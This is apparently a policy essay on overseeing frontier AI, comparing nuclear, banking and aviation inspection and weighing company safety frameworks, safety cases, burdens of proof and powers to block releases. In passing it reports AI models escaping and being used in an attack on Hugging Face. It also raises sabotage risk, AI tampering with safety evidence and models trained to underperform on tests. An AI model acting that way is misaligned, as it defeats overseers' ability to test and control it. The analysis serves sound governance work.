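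The institute still relies on companies inviting it to test their models. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model or to allow more time for tests, which it needed with Astra. In its first published results, in May 2024, it identified five models only by colours, so readers could not tell which company's model had done badly. A foreign government is in a particularly weak position, because an American company could respond to legal demands from London by testing only with CAISI.

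Visiting evaluators also arrive when a model is nearly finished and leave when the test ends. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could follow decisions as staff make them. At OpenAI, they might have heard about the improvised message board in May and the alert of 27 June. They might then have asked on 7 July what had changed since the last escape, which visitors testing GPT-5.6 Sol for release would not have known to ask.

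Anthropic voluntarily let METR employees work inside the company, which shows that embedding outside examiners is practical. But officials with a legal right to be there could keep asking questions even after the company wanted them to stop.

Sixty residents, ten at each of the six companies that signed the September commitment, would cost $30 million a year at $500,000 each, including salaries, security and equipment. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend more than ten times as much annually on their own evaluation work. Hiring the residents would be harder than funding them, because most federal salaries stop at around $200,000, a fraction of what a strong AI researcher can earn. Congress would probably need to allow special pay for these posts.

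### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island the following year. A plant normally has at least two. The owner must give them office space and the same immediate access to the site that its own employees have, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC publishes the inspection reports. It recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry, which plants must pay regardless of the findings.

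The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally moved inspectors after about seven years at most, to stop them from becoming too friendly with the people they watch. Its rules on rotation and unannounced access would transfer well to an AI company. Unannounced access would be especially useful, since staff could otherwise tidy up a test environment before a visit.

On-site inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the coolant. The leak had gone on for years, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have noticed it. A few months before the discovery,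 NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the cost to the owner had influenced that decision.

The comparison with resident inspectors at nuclear plants fails because a reactor is a fixed machine with an approved design. Inspectors check it against thousands of pages of technical requirements, and most of what they look at one month will still be there the next. An AI company may train a new model, change its filters and launch thousands of agents within a week, and there are no equivalent requirements to check them against. Resident evaluators would have to spend much more of their time deciding what to look at.

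### Examiners in banks

Bank examiners review records somewhat like an AI company's, including internal models, risk limits and committee minutes. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of large banks at least once a year, and the biggest have examiner teams all year round. The examiners can see almost any document. For one year after leaving, a senior examiner may not take a paid job at a bank they supervised. A government could apply the same rule to AI evaluators from the day it hires them.

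Two failures show the limits of bank supervision. Wells Fargo employees trying to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main supervisor, admitted in a 2017 review that its examiners had learned in 2010 of about 700 staff complaints that sales incentives were being abused, and had not followed them up properly. At Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings, roughly three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision found that officials had been too slow to force the bank to fix them.

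In both cases the examiners had the evidence but no deadline after which an unanswered finding automatically led to a consequence. A resident examiner at an AI company would need such a deadline too, or the list of open findings could grow in the same way while the company kept releasing models.

Banking is a poor guide to whether examiners should publish their reports on AI companies. Bank supervisors keep their reports secret, partly because a bad one could cause depositors to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. AI companies have no depositors, and although losing customers after a critical report would hurt a company's revenue, it would not make the model more dangerous. Bank examiners also have agreed measures of a bank's health, such as the ratio of its capital to its risky assets, while nobody has a comparable number for the safety of an AI model.

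### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American law has long allowed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate the certification of parts of an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. By the late 2010s, Boeing was paying about 1,500 people who did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told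 the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to replace 1,500 people. AI regulators should likewise delegate routine work, such as repeating tests and reading logs, to private auditors. Government staff should decide for themselves which dangers an audit must cover, whether the evidence meets the standard, and what to do about an objection like the security researcher's memo in the hypothetical file.

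The comparison with Boeing is too generous to AI companies in one way, because Boeing's delegates had a legal duty to represent the FAA, which could ground the aircraft and eventually did. An AI company's safety team has no such duty to the public. The comparison is also too harsh, because the FAA had decades of detailed standards and still delegated too much to the manufacturer, whereas governments have no AI standards of that kind yet and so have had little to delegate.

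### Setting the standard and applying it

If the government does the examining, mistakes may go unnoticed when one agency both sets the standard and applies it. Executive Order 14409 gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, authority to set the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. A threshold set too low would needlessly delay harmless models, while one set too high could let a dangerous model pass.

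The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding assessors from federally funded research and development centers. These are non-profit laboratories that work almost entirely for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and cybersecurity experience. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the programme through which outside assessors check cloud computing services before agencies use them. Under FedRAMP, the cloud company usually hires its own assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. The federation's version avoids this because the centers take no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

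Many regulators, including the NRC and the FAA, both write rules and enforce them, but they publish those rules, invite comments on them and have to defend them in court. The NSA's threshold is secret, so those checks are missing. The federation's objection is therefore stronger for classified tests than it would be for CAISI or a new licensing office working in public.

The proposed remedy is only partial. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the centers. The NSA is also the main sponsor of one center the federation names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Its scientists would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they would be checking the work of the agency that funds them. Congress could instead have the GAO recheck a sample of the NSA's decisions. The GAO has staff with security clearances and does not depend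 on the Pentagon for its budget, but it would have to borrow or hire technical experts.

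## What counts as safe enough, and how strictly to judge it

Two examiners can agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about whether the company should have gone ahead. They may apply different standards for how safe a model must be, or share a standard but differ in how readily they accept the company's word that the model meets it. A law has to settle both points, because a demanding standard achieves little if the examiner defers to the company on everything.

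The hypothetical company's model solved 94 of 200 hacking tasks, three points below the company's threshold. An examiner could ask whether the company followed its own framework, whether it took reasonable care, whether the model stayed below a threshold the government set, or whether the company could defend a complete argument that the release was safe.

### A framework the company can rewrite

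The American state laws mostly hold a company to its own safety framework. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A company knows its models better than legislators do and can update a framework faster than they can amend a law, but it can also lower the framework's standards before it has to meet them.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's changelog and GovAI's comparison of versions document several changes that loosened or narrowed a framework:

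| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The risks may have changed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves persuasion out of the framework | Usage rules and investigations of misuse will cover it |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Few employees could do it, so the risk barely changes |
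| February 2026 | Anthropic turns security against state-level attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry | Acting alone could leave less careful rivals in front |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's threshold for automated research no longer covers steady progress that would be far slower without AI | The threshold should capture runaway acceleration |

Fortune (2025) reported that the first change had drawn criticism. OpenAI attached conditions to that change, under which it would announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Some changes made a framework stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

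On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. The public still got some of the analysis, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but an examiner could no longer have insisted on the rest.

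GovAI makes a serious argument for such changes. It points out that the old framework gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly protections or a pause. The promise to pause also had an escape clause in a footnote. GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. This argument defends Anthropic's candour well, but it does not justify using the company's framework as a legal standard.

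Vague wording can let a company apply a safety framework more loosely without changing the text. In its dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI argued that the missing safeguards were required only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy.

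The attack on Hugging Face led to a similar dispute over the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnson, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached this level. But he noted that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones used in the attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

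OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May 2026 and keeps separate from its older Preparedness Framework. The promise to halt development appears only in the older document, so breaking it might not violate the duty to follow a published framework. California could still argue that the promise was misleading. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

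Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, defends company frameworks as a starting point in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he wrote shortly before joining OpenAI. He accepts that auditors would at first only check companies against their own documents. But he argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading companies are best placed to try, and that auditors could develop common standards as they gain experience.

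That is reasonable for the first few years, provided companies cannot weaken the documents. A legislature could require examiners to judge each decision by the framework in force when testing began, and require a regulator to approve any weaker version before it takes effect.

### Reasonable care

Under a duty of reasonable care, an examiner would ask what a careful developer would have done, regardless of what the framework required. Courts already judge drivers, doctors and manufacturers this way. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm.

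Suppose the longer hacking test would cost the hypothetical company $10 million in delay, and skipping it adds a 0.5% chance of an attack that does $1 billion in damage. P × L is $5 million, which is less than the cost of the test, so the company may skip it. If the added chance is 2%, P × L is $20 million and skipping the test is careless. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance here, so the court would have to choose between experts.

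One great advantage of the standard over company frameworks is that a whole industry can fail it. In 1932, Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet standard equipment. This matters in AI because, as GovAI notes, many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to take reasonable care, but the governor vetoed it. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) mentions "due care" only in its introductory findings, which create no duty. A general duty would also leave developers unsure what it required until courts had decided some cases, probably after someone had suffered harm.

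### Fixed thresholds

With a fixed public threshold, a company knows in advance what it must achieve. Aircraft designers, for example, must show that a failure likely to destroy an airliner should occur less than about once per billion flight hours. They can estimate this because they know how often parts fail. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a model will help someone carry out an attack.

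AI thresholds therefore rely on test scores, which go out of date. Astra scored far above OpenAI's 31% threshold on virology questions, and later models will probably do the same. A law banning models above that score would soon ban nearly every new model, including those with excellent safeguards. Companies could also train models to do badly on the test.

OpenAI uses some test results to rule out a dangerous capability, but not to establish that a model has it. A fixed threshold can similarly help identify which models need close review, but it cannot show whether a particular release is safe.

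### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

The hypothetical company might claim that releasing its model without extra safeguards will not make serious cyberattacks much more likely. To support this, it would have to defend each of these statements:

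- the model fails more than half of the 200 tasks;
- the tasks fairly represent the attacks that matter;
- attackers with more time or better tools would not get much more out of the model than the testers did;
- the company would notice if any of this stopped being true, and could respond in time.

The score of 47% supports only the first statement. The testers' note about the time limit casts doubt on the third, so the company would have to answer the note to complete its argument. It could still pass under its own framework without doing so.

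Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each of its capability thresholds. For a fairly weak model, the argument might be that it cannot sabotage anything important. For a stronger model, the developer would have to rely on monitoring, limits on what the model can access, and evidence that it is not inclined to deceive. Once AI does much of the research behind a safety case, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the AI has tampered with the evidence.

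Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. In its legal framework, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning, which is a useful part of a safety case. A regulator could start by asking for these records.

A company may write a safety case merely to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A regulator should therefore have someone try to refute each safety case before accepting it. With that protection, safety cases are the best of the four standards for the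 most capable models, because the company has to explain how its evidence supports its decision.

### Which harms count

Whichever standard a law uses, it must also specify which harms matter. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Science does not determine these numbers, and a July 2025 version of the bill used 100 deaths.

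The definition leaves out harms that add up across many incidents. If a model helped criminals steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court might treat each theft as a separate incident that falls well below the limit. Election manipulation and mass surveillance could also do enormous damage without causing deaths, injuries or property losses on this scale. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including lawful military use, and information that people could find in a similar form without using an AI model.

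The bigger gap is that the definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but SB 53 gives no figure for either word. A company could call a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths immaterial, an examiner could disagree, and the definition would not help them settle it.

Companies do not always use "catastrophic risk" in this sense. In its policy, Anthropic reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and declines to adopt any statutory definition. An attack that killed 60 people could therefore be a catastrophe under California law but not under the policy. OpenAI's legal framework, which must also satisfy European rules, covers election interference and other harmful manipulation. The company had moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework a year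 earlier.

### How much to defer to the company

Courts have long had to choose how strictly to review government decisions. Their methods can be adapted to reviewing AI companies' safety decisions.

The least intense form of scrutiny is a process review. Anthropic promises to commission one from an outside party about once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". When Anthropic checked its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had departed from its policy by completing one round of tests three days late, which could not have hidden a danger. It had also departed from the policy by running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and this could have hidden a danger.

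Under a stricter standard, a court judges whether the choice was reasonable. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed the government's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. Officials doubted that automatic belts would save many lives but had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court ruled that they had to examine the relevant evidence and connect it rationally to their choice.

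The head of safety at the hypothetical company made a similar mistake by approving the release without addressing the testers' note. An examiner applying this test would send the decision back to the company, which might then reach the same decision for better reasons.

In the most intense form, which lawyers call *de novo* review, the examiner decides afresh. The examiner could demand the longer test even if the company had given respectable reasons for skipping it. The examiner needs enough staff and access to form an independent view. This form of review may also make officials too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster but may never notice a useful model they held back.

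Courts defer to government agencies partly because the legislature gave them the decision and elected officials can hold them to account. Neither reason applies to an AI company. Its expertise justifies some deference about how to run a test, but it has no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. For most releases, examiners should check whether the company's decision was reasonable, but for models above the highest public threshold they should make their own decision.

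### Who has to prove what

Often the evidence will not settle whether a model is safe, and the outcome will then depend on who bears the burden of proof. The hypothetical company's score of 47% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Suppose the law requires 95% confidence. If the company had to prove that the model's true score was below 50%, it would need a result of about 88 tasks or fewer. If the government had to prove that the true score was above 50%, the government would need a result of about 112 or more. The result was 94, so neither side can prove its case, and the model needs extra safeguards only if the burden is on the company.

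OpenAI has sometimes accepted this burden voluntarily. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, and it was similarly cautious with Astra. A law should put the burden on every frontier developer before release, since the developer holds the evidence and can run more tests. But nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, so the law must also specify how much doubt is acceptable.

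### How often a reviewer will be wrong

Suppose examiners review 20 models, of which 2 are dangerous, and they hold back 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, they will hold back 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones, and miss 0.4 dangerous ones. Only about 47% of the models they hold back (1.6 of 3.4) will be dangerous.

The table shows how the averages change with the assumptions:

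| Assumptions for 20 models | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held | Share of held models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 47% |
| Only 1 model is dangerous | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 30% |
| 6 models are dangerous | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 77% |
| Stricter review: catches 95%, wrongly holds 30% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 26% |
| More deferential review: catches 50%, wrongly holds 2% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 74% |
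| Better evidence: catches 95%, wrongly holds 5% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 68% |

More than half of the models held in the original example were safe. A company could complain about this, but it does not show that the review was too strict. A much smaller share of the models held by the deferential examiners were safe, yet those examiners let half of the dangerous models through.

Compared with the original example, the stricter examiners catch 0.3 more dangerous models and hold 3.6 more safe ones, so they hold 12 more safe models for each additional dangerous one they catch. Stricter review is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than 12 times as much harm as holding a safe one. If only 1 model in 20 is dangerous, that ratio rises to about 25. The case for strict review therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, as well as on how much harm delay does.

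Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error at once, which is a strong reason to give examiners deep access before making them stricter. Nobody knows the true error rates for AI models, and they will be hard to learn because people may eventually notice the harm from a dangerous model that examiners missed, but they can't observe what would have happened if a blocked model had been released. Regulators could estimate the rates by giving examiners test cases with known answers, such as models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous.

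### Published and secret criteria

A developer cannot aim for a standard that it is not allowed to read. In June 2026, when the US government was restricting frontier releases, Ball complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He meant this literally, since even the administration did not seem to know. Ball predicted that the administration would refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard. He also worried that any eventual standard might stay secret, because Executive Order 14409 relies on classified testing.

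There are good security reasons to keep some of the material secret. Publishing the tests could spoil them or help attackers, and the same risks justify some of the companies' own redactions. A detailed list of dangerous abilities could also reveal what American intelligence agencies can do or fear most.

But these reasons apply much more to the tests than to the standard itself. A government could announce that it will closely review any model able to break into a well-defended power network without human help, while keeping secret the networks and flaws used in the test. OpenAI has published a similar definition of its Critical level, with no obvious benefit to attackers. The government could also publish what evidence a company must submit, who has to prove what, and how long the review may take.

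If all of this stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats two companies alike. That is especially worrying when the government is in a dispute with one of them. A company whose model fails should at least learn which part of the standard it failed, in a classified briefing if necessary, so it can fix the problem or challenge the finding.

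## Powers to delay or block a release

A company may want to release a model even after an examiner has found it too dangerous. The government's legal powers determine whether it can stop the release. From weakest to strongest, the possible powers are notice, testing without a veto, a waiting period, an emergency order and a licence.

| Power | Who must act | Who has to prove what | If the government does nothing |
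|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company tells the government about the model | Nobody has to prove anything | The release goes ahead |
| Testing without a veto | The company submits the model and the government tests it | Nobody, though a bad result may count against the company later | The release goes ahead, at the latest when a deadline passes |
| Waiting period | The company gives notice and waits | The government usually has to justify a longer delay | The release goes ahead when the period ends |
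| Emergency order | The government orders the company to stop | The government must show a danger | The company may release the model or keep it in use |
| Licence | The company applies and the government decides | The company must show that the model is safe enough | The company has to keep waiting |

The last column matters most when a regulator is short of staff. A regulator that falls behind holds back safe models along with dangerous ones under a licence, but lets dangerous models through under the other four powers.

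### Notice and testing

The European Union relies on notice before a release. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model has passed, or will pass, the computing threshold for systemic risk. A company that follows the EU's code of practice can release a model without waiting for a reply to its Model Report. The original FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), Representative Obernolte's bill of July 2026, is looser because, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer could publish its transparency report at the moment of deployment.

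The hypothetical company whose model solved 94 of 200 hacking tasks could therefore publish its report on 10 March and release the model at the same time. An official who noticed the one-hour time limit could ask the company to withdraw the model but could not require it to do so.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a stronger power in a blueprint for federal law. CAISI, the government's testing office, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Khan (2026) argues that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. A company might even gain by answering CAISI's questions slowly. Congress could prevent that by pausing the deadline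 until the company had supplied everything CAISI needed.

Khan also objects that the blueprint doesn't define "severe risk" and that it depends on tests nobody has developed, such as a way to measure how far AI has begun to improve itself. Because OpenAI wants federal law to override state law, Congress could end the states' rules years before CAISI was ready to replace them. Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar complaint about the original FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws at once but rely on a market of private auditors that might take years to set up.

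Government testing can influence a company even when the government cannot block a release. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the company released it anyway, victims would have strong evidence in court. In its blueprint, OpenAI accepts that developers should be liable for severe harms and should not get a blanket exemption. But as Khan notes, OpenAI states this as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to work out the rules.

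The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 also starts with testing. It would set up a federal testing programme and give the Secretary of Energy 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress. The programme would also prepare options, including nationalisation, for controlling superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives the government a fixed time to examine a model before a company may release it. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but once it ends, the companies may merge unless officials get a court order to stop them.

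Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary waiting period in which developers give the government access to a covered frontier model for 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order leaves unclear what happens after the 30 days, or when anyone else may have the model. The administration originally planned 90 days but shortened the period to overcome the industry's doubts.

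A compulsory 30-day wait would have been more than long enough to settle the doubt about the hypothetical model, since the longer test would take eight days. If the company gave notice on 6 March, when the head of safety approved the release, it could not release the model until 5 April, almost four weeks late. If it gave notice on 8 February, it could keep to its launch date, but examiners would be testing an unfinished version. They would need a quick way to check that later changes had not made the model more dangerous.

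### What a delay costs

Competing models improve while a release is delayed. METR estimated in November 2026 that the time horizon of leading models, or how long a software task they can complete, doubles every 109.6 days. If this trend continues, the time horizon would grow by about 21% during a 30-day review and 77% during a 90-day review. For example, a 20-hour time horizon would increase to about 24 hours after 30 days and 35 hours after 90 days.

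These figures are a reasonable guide to how far one company could fall behind if it alone waited. They overstate the competitive disadvantage of a wait that applies to every company, because no company would fall behind another. But the public would get every model later. With a universal 30-day wait, the tasks that the best public model could complete at any given time would be about 17% shorter than without the wait (1 − 1/1.21). With a 90-day wait, those tasks would be about 43% shorter.

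The calculation assumes that the wait doesn't slow research, and it doesn't estimate the money or lives lost by waiting. A model that can complete 21% longer tasks is not necessarily 21% more useful, especially outside software. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of waiting, such as time for hospitals to fix weaknesses in their computers that the new model could exploit.

Reviewing every model for a short time can cause more delay than mistakenly blocking a few. In the earlier example, 18 of the 20 models were safe, so a 30-day wait for every model would delay the safe ones by a combined 540 days. Wrongly blocking an average of 1.8 safe models for 90 days each would cause only 162 days of delay. But without a waiting period, examiners would have less time to gather evidence and would probably make more mistakes. Companies can reduce the 540 days by giving the government a nearly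 finished model while they complete their own tests.

### Emergency orders and recalls

Where the government relies on emergency orders, a company can go ahead until an official finds a danger. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the whole model, cover only certain customers or uses, or last only until a particular safeguard was in place.

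The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out the procedure:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
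3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary must replace it with a final order based on a written finding.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

If the company requested a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order. A Secretary who missed that deadline could not issue another provisional order unless the facts were materially different. The company would therefore benefit at every stage if the Secretary failed to act. The penalties are much heavier than those in the bill's disclosure rules, with fines of up to $10 million for each day of a violation and up to ten years in prison for someone who wilfully violates an order.

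The bill requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the Commerce Department has already published methods that apply. A Secretary who never published any methods would therefore never have to prepare an assessment. Congress could close this gap by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

The more serious weakness is that the power covers few cases. The risk must be "present or impending", and the harm must be at least as large as in California's definition of catastrophic risk. A score of 47% and an unanswered memo would not come close to proving such a risk. The private auditors in the bill would apply a broader test, asking whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, but a model could fail that test without presenting an imminent danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill leaves the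 decision to release seriously threatening models with their developers. That objection seems right for any danger short of an emergency.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders. An official could try to avoid the procedure by claiming that a risk was serious but not imminent and relying on another law.

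The European Commission has a broader power under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can request that a company "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where this is necessary and appropriate, without having to show an imminent danger. A company that ignores the request risks the same fines as for breaking its disclosure duties. The AI Office may first hold talks with the company, and the Commission can make any resulting promises legally binding. The Commission has to start the process and justify the measure, and the model stays on sale if it does nothing.

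A legislature can also forbid dangerous releases without asking an official to approve each one. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The developer would have first judged whether a risk was unreasonable. The state would then have had to persuade a court that the developer was wrong, possibly after the harm had happened.

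### Licences

A company that needs a licence cannot release a model until the government agrees. The hypothetical company whose test result was too close to the threshold to be conclusive could therefore no longer release its model by default. It would first have to run the longer test, add safeguards or make a better argument.

China already has something close to a licensing system. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies have to complete both before they launch a chatbot. They submit their documents to the local office of the internet regulator, and officials test the model. The national office makes the final decision, and the company has to wait until it does.

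The assessment mainly concerns what a model says. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. The company draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and the model must give acceptable answers to 90% of them. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer. A model could pass all of these tests and still be able to break into a power network, so even a strong power to block releases does little against catastrophic risks if the regulator tests for something else.

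In the United States, OpenAI openly called for licensing in 2023. Governments then moved towards published safety frameworks instead, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. Even in June 2026, the draft that became the FRONTIER Act offered only a voluntary testing programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. By early December there were three bills in Congress that would let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

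| Bill | Power over a release | Who tests the model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FRONTIER Act, July | Emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risks | Licensed private bodies | Overridden |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Licensed private bodies | Still apply |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies | Still apply |
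| MONITOR Act | The government must approve an advanced model before its release | Independent verification organisations | Still apply |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the strongest of the bills on the scale used here, because a company would have to wait for approval even if the government did nothing. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which Conner (2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

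Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill overall. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and CAISI could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much computing power and other inputs they use. It could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, in effect banning research done entirely by AI. These powers would apply much earlier in development than a licence to release a finished model. But the blocking power would have no effect unless the Secretary used it, so an inactive or sympathetic Secretary would weaken this bill more than they would weaken the MONITOR Act.

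The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also promise emergency powers for cases of "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that these powers would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling at METR's rate, it would double five times in those 18 months, and the first models to face the new standards would complete tasks 32 times as long as today's.

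None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. In September, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described a proposal that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not agreed how much power the government should have.

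The companies disagree too. Khan reports that eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed tests modelled on aircraft certification, with the government able to block or reverse a deployment that failed them. By October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that the leaked text was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A company that supports a blocking power in principle may therefore not accept a law that creates a strong one.

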